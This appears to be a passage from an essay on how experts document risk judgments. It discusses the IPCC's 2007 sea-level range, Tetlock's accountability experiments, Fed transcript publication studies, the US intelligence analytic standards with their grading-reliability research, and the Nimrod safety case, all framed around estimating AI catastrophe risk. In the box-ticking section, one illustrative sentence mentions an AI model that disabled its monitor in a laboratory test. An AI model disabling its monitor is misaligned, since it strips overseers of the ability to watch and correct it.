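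The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, who had been in the German delegation that helped approve the summary, broke down the numbers on the blog RealClimate (2007). In the warmest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warmer water, 12 cm from glaciers, −3 cm from snowfall and melting on the two ice sheets, and 3 cm from the faster ice flow already under way. The total is 40 cm, and the ice sheets' net contribution is zero.

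Many readers took the report as good news. Rahmstorf lists media articles that said the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 cm to 59 cm. The 88 cm figure, from the IPCC's 2001 report, included an extra 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, and the 59 cm figure had no such allowance. Without the allowance, and with Rahmstorf's adjustments for the end date and the width of the range, the 2001 figure is about 62 cm. The top of the published range had therefore fallen by almost a third, even though the models' projections had barely changed and scientists had become less sure about the ice.

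Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, complained that the IPCC's search for agreement focused policy-makers' attention on expected outcomes. In the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they argue that the IPCC could have asked experts for their judgments about the ice over the longer term. Susan Solomon and other scientists defended the report in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), calling several of the critics' statements misleading and pointing to the written caveats. In their *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that a number in a prominent table grabs attention while the qualifications often go unread, and that people were quoting 59 cm without any. The press coverage supports them on this point.

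Later estimates were higher. RealClimate (2010) lists four broad assessments and six papers that all concluded the rise by 2100 could exceed a metre, and Climate Central reports that by 2009, studies that included melting ice were projecting a rise of 2.4 to 6.2 feet (0.7 to 1.9 metres). These are forecasts, so they can't prove that the 2007 range was too low, but measurements give some independent support. Between 1961 and 2003 the sea rose by 1.8 mm a year, compared with 1.2 mm in the models, although Rahmstorf accepts that the gap might fall within the margins of error.

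The missing term could in principle have lowered the projection. According to a note on a chart in the full IPCC (2007) report, the recent speed-up of the ice might prove temporary, which would take 0.02 metres off. That is very little compared with the possible addition of 0.1 to 0.2 metres or more. An exclusion rule can bias a projection in either direction, but anyone who compared these sizes could see that it would probably make this one too low.

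### How much the rule was to blame

The lack of published literature only partly explains why the IPCC stopped giving a long-term estimate for the West Antarctic ice sheet. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) used interviews and IPCC documents to trace how the panel went from giving an estimate in 2001 to giving none in 2007. Its conclusions, which the climate scientist Curry (2012) quotes at length in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, list new observations first, but also blame new writing teams and the way the IPCC had divided up the chapters. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, declined to give a range for the ice. Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, gave one for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated how confident it was. Both groups worked under IPCC rules,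 so the rules alone can't explain the difference. The scientists interviewed never mentioned pressure to agree.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, say Working Group I could instead have used the existing models and warned about their flaws, presented several rough estimates side by side, or labelled its figures a probable lower bound. The group passed over the rough estimates partly because the work was new and had not been peer reviewed, although the writing team had access to some of it. Several IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues grant that this may be true, but think it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious.

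They also suggest that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". If so, the experts believed one number and published another, but this is one man's impression. Oppenheimer co-wrote both of these later analyses as well as the 2007 criticism, so the analyses do not come from a neutral party.

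The sea-level case fits the problem of tacit knowledge only loosely, because the scientists could explain what worried them. They had watched glaciers accelerate but lacked an accepted method for converting that into centimetres of sea-level rise. The case does show the effect of withholding a number until someone has published a basis for it, which would affect an expert with a hunch at least as much.

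### Prejudice, noise and track records

Defenders of documentation can reply that much of what experts can't explain deserves to be left out. An unexplained adjustment may reflect what the expert's colleagues believe, what her employer would like, or her mood that day. Kahneman and Klein cite good evidence for the last possibility. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out a formula for each clinician that imitated how they usually weighed the test's eleven scores. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they kept only the part of each clinician's judgment that followed a rule and left out variation that was, on balance, noise.

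That helped the clinicians, and it is close to what a documentation requirement does. But the clinicians all worked from the same sheet of scores, so expertise could add little, whereas the nurses could observe the babies directly. An expert's unexplained adjustment is suspect if she has seen only what everyone else has read, but there is more reason to keep it if she has spent years with systems that outsiders can't inspect.

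A track record can show whether a hunch is useful even when the expert can't explain it. Suppose an expert answers many questions that close within a year and always writes down two probabilities, 20% from the stated evidence alone and 40% with her hunch included. If the events happen 40% of the time, the estimates with the hunch have an average Brier score of 0.48 and those without it 0.56. Lower is better, so the hunch helps. If the events happen only 20% of the time, the scores are 0.40 and 0.32, and she should leave the hunch out. Ruling out luck would take something like a hundred such questions. She might find that many by predicting which safeguards will hold.

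### An entry for the unexplained part

One remedy is to add a line to the evidence record for "judgment not explained by the evidence above". The first expert in the table would write a ratio of 3 there, say what experience she thinks it comes from, and publish both estimates, 9.5% without her hunch and 24% with it. She would not need to invent reasons, readers could remove her hunch by dividing the odds by 3, and anyone who wanted to know more would know what to ask her about. This would also produce the pairs of numbers that a track record requires.

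The IPCC's reports show how readers might treat such an entry. The 2001 report made a similar allowance for land ice, shown as an outer pair of dashed lines around the range from the models. The allowance was worth having, since measured sea level tended to follow the upper line up to 2006. But readers had to look in an appendix to find out what it contained, and journalists later compared the outer figure with a 2007 range that had no such allowance. In 2007 the German delegation proposed removing ice flow from the table and discussing it in the text, giving 3 cm at current rates and 10 cm, 20 cm or more as possibilities. The proposal found no support. It would have made the table cleaner, but readers were already skipping the caveats and would probably have skipped this one too.

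The chart in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* is a better example. It shows the 2007 model range as a dark bar and the poorly understood contribution from the ice as a lighter extension on top. Anyone who reads the total can therefore see that part of it is less well understood. For a probability, this means printing both figures wherever either one appears, because a label in a separate document will soon go missing.

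The entry is hard to fill in. If people can't tell what moved them, the expert can't be sure how much of her 24% comes from the published evidence and how much from the hunch. It would help if she gave her full estimate first and then rated the stated evidence, leaving a colleague to work out the remainder. The colleague would divide the odds for her full estimate, 0.316, by the odds without the hunch, 0.105, to get the ratio of 3. Had she rated the stated evidence at 3 instead of 2, the same 24% would have left an unexplained ratio of only 2, so the entry is a rough guide to how much is missing.

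Reviewers could also make the entry useless by marking down every record with a large unexplained part, because experts would then understate that part and go back to inventing reasons. If reviewers accept everything without question, the entry can hide prejudice. A sensible middle course is to let the entry be as large as the expert likes, but ask which narrower, checkable question her experience bears on. If she answers "whether this safeguard will still work next year", her reader can test that, but if she can only say that catastrophe feels likely, he has good reason to stay close to the 9.5%.

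## When does a record protect its author instead of informing its reader?

Defensive documentation can begin without any dishonesty. An expert who plays down her hunch because a reviewer might mark it down is writing for whoever may later judge her, rather than for the person who will use the estimate.

### From an imagined critic to a safer record

An author protecting herself imagines someone opening the file after something has gone wrong, looking for a person to blame. She guesses what that reader would accept and adjusts the record to fit, whether by choosing which evidence to include, hedging, or changing the estimate.

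The considerations an expert rejected are among the most useful things she can write down, and among the most dangerous for her. Suppose an engineer warned the expert behind "10% by 2100" that a certain safeguard would fail, and she decided he was wrong. Anyone using her estimate would want to know about the warning and why she dismissed it. But if the safeguard does fail, an inquiry will quote her note about the warning first, so she is safer leaving it out.

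Hedging is easier. She could add that "a substantially higher or lower probability cannot be excluded", which will be true whatever happens and won't help anyone decide anything. Or she could publish 6% instead of 10%, because 6% is the average of two survey medians and few people get into trouble for agreeing with a survey. A reader who had already seen the survey would then think a second source had confirmed it.

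An expert who wants to avoid blame may overstate a risk or understate it. Tetlock and Mellers describe an excuse they call "I-made-the-right-mistake", in which an analyst who overrated an enemy points out that underrating him would have been far worse. An expert who expects to use that excuse has a reason to inflate her estimate. If she works for a company that sells AI, she may be more afraid of sounding alarmist, and so have a reason to lower it. A reader who doesn't know whose criticism she feared can't correct for either bias.

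Defensive entries are hard to spot by their wording. If a doctor writes "patient advised to return if the pain gets worse", the sentence may help both the next doctor and the first doctor's lawyer. It makes more sense to ask whether a reader would act differently without the entry than to guess why the author wrote it.

### What people write for an audience they know

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) measured how people adapt to an audience they expect to face. They asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their opinions afterwards in a taped conversation with another participant. The researchers told some of them that this person was liberal, told others that the person was conservative,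 and told the rest nothing about the person's views.

Half the people wrote down their thoughts on the policies before rating them, and the other half gave their ratings first. Two trained scorers graded the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3.

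| Expected audience | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, rating given first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, rating given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. Among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving ratings, those who expected to meet a liberal rated 0.7 points higher than the anonymous group, and those who expected to meet a conservative rated 0.4 points lower. Those who didn't know their audience's views gave ratings close to the anonymous group's, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to be anticipating objections from both sides. Among people who gave their ratings before writing, those who expected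 a conversation wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous group. They appear to have concentrated on defending the ratings they had already given.

People who gave their ratings before listing their thoughts did not shift towards the audience's views, although they too knew whom they would meet. The researchers had expected the shift to happen automatically, with or without time to think. Those who did shift seem to have reasoned their way to their new ratings. They listed more thoughts that suited the audience, even though the researchers had promised to keep those pages confidential, and these thoughts accounted for much of the shift. Someone who writes a defensive record may therefore be quite sincere, because she has imagined her reader's point of view, found some merit in it, and come to believe much of what she writes.

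The differences in complexity are small for a seven-point scale. Opinions on capital punishment also have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became more accurate. But it does suggest that an institution should care whether it asks for the estimate or the reasons first. When reasons come first and experts know what the institution wants to hear, their estimates may drift towards it. Asking for the estimate first may bring it closer to what the expert really thinks, but her reasons are then likely to be a defence of it. The most self-critical thinking came from people who wrote before committing themselves and could not tell what their audience wanted.

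When people learn that they will have to answer for a judgment also matters. In a murder-trial study described in a 1985 essay by Tetlock, accountability made people process the evidence more carefully only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. The worst time to tell an expert that she must document her work is probably after she has finished.

These results complicate the advice that an expert should state her full estimate before she rates the published evidence, since committing to it publicly might lead her to spend the rest of the record defending it. Giving ratings first did not make the anonymous group's thoughts any simpler, so the expert might avoid this problem by keeping her first estimate from anyone who will judge her, working through the evidence, and only then committing to a figure.

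People who feel insecure may be especially likely to defend themselves. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were at risk and they answered to a sceptical board. Having to account for themselves made it harder to admit a mistake.

### The transcripts that nobody knew about

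Some of the best evidence from working experts comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and from then on members assumed that the public would eventually read what they said.

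Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress he feared that publishing transcripts of its policy meetings would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". His prediction was weak evidence, because he had an obvious interest in keeping the meetings private. But researchers could test it, because the transcripts cover the years before and after members learned that other people would read them.

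Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said in debate before and after the change. Members became less willing to voice dissent, both on the interest rate and on the committee's statement about which way it was leaning next.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the size of the effect from meetings held between 1970 and 2008. It counts a member as disagreeing if the interest rate he recommended differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterwards, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and 4 for regional presidents. The researchers adjusted for economic forecasts, but acknowledge that this only partly removes the effect of changing economic conditions.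 The difference between governors and presidents is more reliable, because both groups sat in the same meetings and faced the same economy.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked at more than dissent. They counted words, statements, questions and figures, sorted members' remarks into topics by computer, and compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after. They also analyzed each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, separately from its discussion of what to do, in which members have to respond to the chairman's proposal and to one another.

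| Average change per member after November 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −16% |
| Questions | no clear change | −29% |
| Figures quoted | +53% | +45% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures in them, and the policy discussion had less back-and-forth. This looks a lot like what Greenspan feared, but the economy had also changed, and after 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections.

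To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Economic news and light editing should affect both groups about equally, but newcomers have more to gain or lose from a public transcript because they are still making their reputations. The researchers estimated the change in the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed.

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of figures rose by about four per meeting relative to veterans', an increase equal to roughly half the earlier average. Newcomers also brought up a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, however, they made 1.6 fewer statements per meeting compared with veterans, when the average member had previously made 6.3. They also covered fewer topics, and judging by those topics, their chance of agreeing with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points relative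 to veterans'.

Three points is a small difference, and the finding depends on how one measures dissent. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison using Meade and Stasavage's own measure, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference could have been due to chance. The fall in questions and statements is better evidence that newcomers became more guarded.

People's own accounts are harder to interpret. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". The remark appeared in a 1987 book, six years before members learned about the transcripts. If he was right, newcomers were already careful around their colleagues, and publication gave them another audience to worry about.

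Some disagreement may also have moved from the meeting into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that when he started, the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, which might help explain why their open disagreement fell more than the presidents' did. But private conversations can't account for everything, because Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they looked at the regional presidents alone.

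### Better prepared, or better covered?

Hansen and colleagues took the extra figures as a sign that members were preparing more. But a nervous member might also quote figures because they look good in a transcript, just as a forecaster might add links to please a grader, so we can't tell from the number of figures why members quoted them.

The researchers therefore also measured whether colleagues took up the topics a member raised, using a method similar to Google's ranking of web pages. After 1993, newcomers had more influence on what others talked about, especially on what Greenspan talked about. This would be surprising if they had only been padding their speeches. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

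One check weakens the researchers' case for better preparation. They reran the analysis on earlier meetings as if the change had come in October 1990, and found a rise of similar size in newcomers' use of figures when discussing the economy. That rise could have been chance, but then some of the later rise might have been too. Or newcomers may already have been quoting more figures before anyone knew about the transcripts.

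Iaryczower and colleagues also find that publication helped, but for a different reason. They built a mathematical model of how members choose between a higher and a lower interest rate, and used it to estimate how often each recommendation suited the economy. In the model, publication makes members more likely to be right in recessions and less likely in booms, with an overall gain. The gain comes mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings towards high or low rates, because they want to look competent and unbiased. Iaryczower and colleagues think extra preparation matters less, since members' large staffs already prepare for them.

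If this is right, the wish to look good can improve a judgment as well as distort it. The finding depends heavily on the model, though, because nobody has an independent list of which recommendations were correct. It also may not apply well to experts on catastrophic risk. Committee members try to seem good at reading the economy, and outsiders eventually learn how the economy did. An expert who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 can only try to seem sensible to her colleagues, which may mean publishing 6%.

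### What delay, secrecy and immunity cost the public

One remedy is to publish the record late. According to the Miami Herald, the Fed's five-year delay is considered a compromise between openness and the fear that quicker release would stifle debate. But all the changes at the Fed happened under that delay. Five years is long enough to stop a stray remark from moving the markets, but many members still have careers to protect when the record comes out.

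The European Central Bank set a 30-year delay on releasing the minutes of its meetings before 2015. By the time they are released, most of the participants' careers will be over, and the minutes will be useful mainly to historians. For AI risk, even five years may be too long, because newer systems will have replaced the ones the expert wrote about, and readers will have made their decisions without knowing her reasons.

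Another remedy is to keep the record confidential, so that the expert can write down the engineer's warning without worrying that it will appear in a newspaper. But her superiors will still read it, and theirs are probably the views she knows best. People in the 1989 experiment shifted towards their audience's views when they knew what those views were. Tetlock and Mellers add that analysts who feel accountable only to each other might start writing only for each other.

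Keeping a record confidential removes most of its value to the public, because outsiders can't redo the expert's calculations or notice that two experts relied on the same experiment. An institution could restore some of that value by letting an outside reviewer with no stake in the answer read the full file and publish a summary.

Legal protection shields an expert from lawsuits, but not from the other readers she may fear. It would mean a lot to a doctor who expects to be sued, and it could encourage experts to issue estimates that they would otherwise keep to themselves. It would probably have done little for the Fed's newcomers, since Hansen and colleagues expected the transcripts to affect members mainly through their professional reputations, which no law can protect. Legal protection also takes away one way for people harmed by a careless expert to hold her responsible. A narrower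 rule could protect an expert who recorded an honest mistake, but not one who falsified the record or hid something she knew.

The public loses nothing if an institution's leaders withhold their views until the records are in. In his 1985 essay, Tetlock singled out a proposal by the political scientist Alexander George for structured debates between advocates from different parts of an organisation. George thought it crucial that nobody knew what the top leaders wanted. Leaders can easily hide their views on a question nobody has discussed yet, but this is nearly impossible if the head of the organisation has already given a probability of AI catastrophe in interviews.

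Open argument may need more protection than the conclusions people reach. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated to lead the Fed in 2026, said in an interview quoted by the Miami Herald that when people think a decision is 60–40, he would like them to argue as if it were 95–5. This is a reasonable way to test an idea, but it creates a misleading record, because later readers of the transcript may think the speaker believed 95–5.

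At the Fed, publication seems to have done the most good in the statements that members prepared in advance and the most harm in the discussion that followed, which also supports treating the two differently. An institution that collects risk estimates could therefore publish each expert's written record immediately and keep the discussion closed for some years. The public would not see who changed whose mind, but it could see how far each expert moved if she published dated estimates from before and after the discussion. The engineer's warning is the hardest item to place. Readers need it in the published record, but the expert is more likely to mention it in the closed discussion, where a colleague can at least ask her why she dismissed it.

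## Do tradecraft standards measure good analysis or only compliance?

An institution can discourage defensive documentation by specifying in advance what a record must contain. US intelligence agencies have done this since 2007. Under their rules, analysts must acknowledge significant information that goes against their judgment, so an analyst who followed the rules could not leave out a warning like the engineer's. Reviewers grade a sample of finished reports against the rules. The grades are meant to show how well analysts follow the rules, not whether analysts who follow them make better judgments.

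### Two failures and nine standards

The rules were a response to two opposite failures. Critics said the agencies had missed the signs of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had then read too much into the evidence in an October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that blaming an agency for one kind of error pushes it towards the other. After missing an attack it warns more readily, and after a false alarm it waits for more evidence, but neither change makes its analysts better at telling real threats from false ones.

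Congress tried to improve the analysis itself. A law passed in 2004 demanded standards of sound analysis and led to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. As Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, recounts, the law began with four standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) raised the number to eight in 2007 and nine in 2015. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, analysts should:

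1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express uncertainty and explain where it comes from;
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. address what matters to the reader, including implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how their judgments differ from earlier ones, or say that they have not changed;
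8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts, maps and other visuals where they help.

The directive gives a paragraph of detail on each standard. For the second, it assigns percentage ranges to words for probability. An analyst who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and wanted to use words would have to call it "very unlikely" or "highly improbable", both of which cover 5% to 20%.

ODNI has since made two technical amendments, neither of which changed the nine standards. One, in late 2022, gave more independence to its analytic ombuds, the official who hears complaints about biased analysis. The other made yearly training in the standards compulsory.

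### Were the reports the problem?

Some critics think Congress fixed the wrong problem. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018), the intelligence scholar John Gentry argues that the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks was not a failure of analysis. He would rather change how agencies are managed and how they communicate with policy-makers.

The Iraq estimate gives this view some support. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from an informant known as Curve Ball. The only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts with the CIA about his credibility. A CIA manager replied that the war was going to happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said", but added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. The first of the nine standards would have required that warning in writing, but if the manager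 was right, the warning would not have changed the decision to go to war.

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, discusses an October 1990 report in which US analysts correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Riehle thinks the report would have scored well on most of the later standards. It had little effect on policy, partly because officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and partly because two of the most senior ones considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia.

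Both cases show that good reports are not enough if decision-makers don't listen. Neither case settles whether the standards make reports better, which matters whenever a decision-maker does listen.

### How reviewers grade a report

Each year, a group within ODNI takes a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard, then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. ODNI reports its findings to Congress.

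The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has a similar system, in which pairs of analysts grade reports from outside their own division. It publishes the scores internally as totals and does not give them to individual authors, because it wants to find out where analysts in general need more training. An author therefore has little to gain from writing to please the graders, unless her own manager applies the same checklist.

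ODNI's graders normally leave out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is hard to assess. A report's grades therefore reflect how analysts present and argue their judgments, not whether those judgments turned out to be right.

### Do raters agree with each other?

Marcoci and colleagues point out that the standards can improve analysis only if different raters give the same report similar scores, high scores go to well-reasoned reports, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They tested the first two assumptions, with funding from ODNI's research agency, and left the third for later work.

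The reports came from a research project in Melbourne, whose members wrote them while testing an online platform for group reasoning. Each report answered a made-up intelligence problem that included all the information needed to solve it. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students had about half an hour to study a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale. They then graded 27 reports, with three students grading each one.

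In the second experiment, 36 different students also did a calibration exercise. In groups of two or three, they had 45 minutes to read a practice report and agree on its grades. Each student then worked alone to grade one of 13 reports from the first experiment.

The simplified scale had eight criteria, and the researchers combined the grades in two ways. They added them up, for a maximum of 24, and they also sorted reports into five categories using rules that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning. The two methods can give very different results. A report with the lowest grade for logic and the highest for everything else would score 21 out of 24 by addition but fall into the bottom category under the rules. A report whose only fault was a poor chart would also fall into the bottom category, which seems too harsh.

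The researchers measured inter-rater reliability, or how closely raters agree, with the intraclass correlation. It is close to 1 if scores differ mainly because the reports differ, and close to 0 if scores for the same report differ as much as scores for different reports. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or higher is good.

| | Without calibration | With calibration |
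|---|---|---|
| Reliability, grades added up | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Reliability, weighted rules | about 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators, grades added up | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators, weighted rules | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The students who had only read the scale hardly agreed. If the standards were mere common sense, as some critics say, these students should have agreed more. Calibration seems to have helped, but the evidence is thin. The two reliability figures after calibration come from ten reports, because absences left the other three with only two raters. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.61 figure runs from below zero to 0.89, so the true reliability could be anything from non-existent to excellent.

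When two students graded the same report without calibration, their totals differed by an average of 5.4 points out of 24. With calibration, they differed by 4.1. The researchers had chosen the 13 reports because students had agreed least about them, and agreement on such reports tends to improve at the next grading by chance alone. But the average difference on these reports had been 5.6, barely more than on the full set, so chance probably explains little of the improvement.

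I would worry more about how the researchers formed the groups.

Students who had practised together later graded the same report, so each group may have developed its own interpretation of the standards. Its members could then agree with one another without agreeing with anyone outside the group.

The correlations suggest that high scores go to better-reasoned reports, at least after calibration. However, the "experienced evaluators" were members of the Melbourne project rating reports that they and their colleagues had written. They agreed well among themselves, but nobody checked their opinions against an independent measure. After calibration, students agreed more about how a report handled uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but they still disagreed substantially about its sources and logic, which matter most.

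*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) reports firmer results from a larger study. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained for two hours, then each graded all 64 reports over four days. The reliability of a single rater's scores was only 0.37. Averaging the scores of two raters raised it to 0.50, three to 0.61, six to 0.77, and all fifteen to 0.90. The paper recommends using at least three raters. ODNI already uses three, but its graders discuss their scores instead of averaging them, which could improve agreement or just let the most forceful grader decide the score.

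Averaging scores helps because individual raters' quirks tend to cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that all the raters share. If fifteen raters are all impressed by tidy headings, they can agree closely on scores that partly reflect formatting rather than the quality of the analysis.

### How box-ticking happens

In a discussion after the 2019 study, one rater complained that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another recalled a report that scored highly without addressing the question. A third found that a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation, while one that explained its probability incorrectly lost marks. This gives analysts a reason to say less, and Marcoci and colleagues worry that such scoring could make them too cautious.

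Raters are tempted to tick boxes because they can quickly see whether a required element is present, but need time and knowledge to judge whether it is any good. For example, the expert who raised her estimate because a model had disabled its monitor in a laboratory test could satisfy the standard on alternatives by adding, "An ordinary software fault could also explain this result, but we judge that unlikely." She could write that in ten seconds. A rater deciding whether it deserves credit would have to learn how the experiment worked and what faults might produce the same result, which is roughly the work the expert skipped. Riehle cites a warning from Tim van Gelder, who helped develop the Melbourne platform, that a tired or bored rater may settle for superficial signs that an analyst has followed the standards.

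Authors can learn the same shortcut. DIA encourages analysts to consult its checklist from the first draft. This usefully reminds them of things they might forget, but it also teaches them what a grader will look for. Josh Kerbel, another critic Riehle cites, fears that agencies will come to define quality only by the standards, and that analysts will have less room for the creative thinking that complex problems need.

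The directive tries to prevent some of this by telling analysts to avoid boilerplate when they explain a change of judgment, and not to dodge difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. These are good instructions, but a grader who doesn't know the subject will struggle to tell whether an analyst has followed them.

### The Nimrod safety case

In one engineering case, box-ticking may have led to deaths. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot-air duct.

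The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. (Some people now propose safety cases for AI systems too.) The manufacturer (BAE Systems) and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it in the years before the accident, and it should have identified this danger. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that they had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years.

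The file listed the part of the aircraft where the fire started, but nobody had properly assessed the danger there. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the job was done. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without properly checking the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

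Having the file may have been worse than having none, because people who might otherwise have asked about fire could assume that somebody had already checked. But we can't tell from a single accident how often safety cases fail, or how many hazards they catch. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping them, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to discourage authors from setting out to prove that an aircraft is safe.

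### The thin evidence for structured techniques

Agencies also try to improve how analysts think before they write. ICD 203 requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias. Agencies teach a set of these, called structured analytic techniques, which make analysts lay out their thinking step by step so that others can criticise it. In one, the analyst lists rival explanations in a table and marks which evidence counts against each. An analyst who really does this has to think about the alternatives, but could add a sentence about them at the end of a report without doing so.

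It is much less clear whether the techniques work. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that there was no evidence for the benefits assumed in compulsory training courses. Marcoci and colleagues describe a later review in which Stephen Coulthart examined twelve techniques from a US government primer. Researchers had studied only six of them and produced credible research on only three, of which one had consistently worked in experiments. The other techniques may still be useful, but agencies had adopted them without finding out whether they were.

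Welton Chang and three co-authors argued in 2018 that some techniques could backfire. A technique meant to reduce overconfidence may produce underconfidence, so that an analyst says 70% when her evidence supports 90%. Splitting a judgment into steps also creates more chances for error. Suppose an expert multiplies four probabilities, each typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, but her answer will still typically be off by a factor of about 2.25. Splitting the question makes her more accurate only if a direct guess would have been further off than that.

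Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, extend the criticism to the agencies' accepted good practice as a whole. They say it reflects the common sense of respected insiders more than the science of judgment, and that parts of it could be lowering the quality of analysis. They offer this as a hypothesis to test.

### What rising scores show

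Defenders of the standards say that reports have improved. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the writing of ICD 203, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". Robert Cardillo, then a senior DIA official, reported in 2010 that his agency's reports were steadily improving against the standards. Bishop, who works for another US intelligence agency, agrees that reports' grades have risen over time.

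Grades could have risen because analysts were reasoning better or just because they had learned what graders reward. ODNI handed out tens of thousands of cards listing the standards, and all new analysts took a course built around them, so grades were likely to rise.

Practising officers make a better case when they describe how the standards help readers. In War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, the army officer James Kwoun imagines a unit reporting that "the enemy will be unable to operate its tanks for the next 48 hours". Analysts at headquarters can't tell whether this comes from one informant, several sources or an assumption, so they don't know how much to rely on it. The third standard, which requires analysts to separate information from judgment, would solve this problem even if it didn't make the forecast more accurate. Kwoun's example is invented, but the forecasting tournament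 also suggests that grading people on their reasoning can help their readers.

Even some critics accept a modest version of this defence. Gentry found that most of the officials he interviewed, especially younger analysts, viewed the standards favourably. Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official, calls most of the standards "fairly commonsensical" and doubts that following them will necessarily make analysis accurate, but thinks they can help analysts avoid pitfalls. Bishop says the standards improve the weakest analysis, if not the strongest. That seems plausible, since a checklist is most useful to analysts who would otherwise forget something on it.

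### What a test of accuracy would take

Tetlock and Mellers say the agencies have placed "a massive institutional bet" on the idea that analysts who follow good process will be more accurate. Neither of the Marcoci studies tested that idea, and Riehle's 2025 review of how agencies judge their reports cites no study comparing scores on the standards with accuracy.

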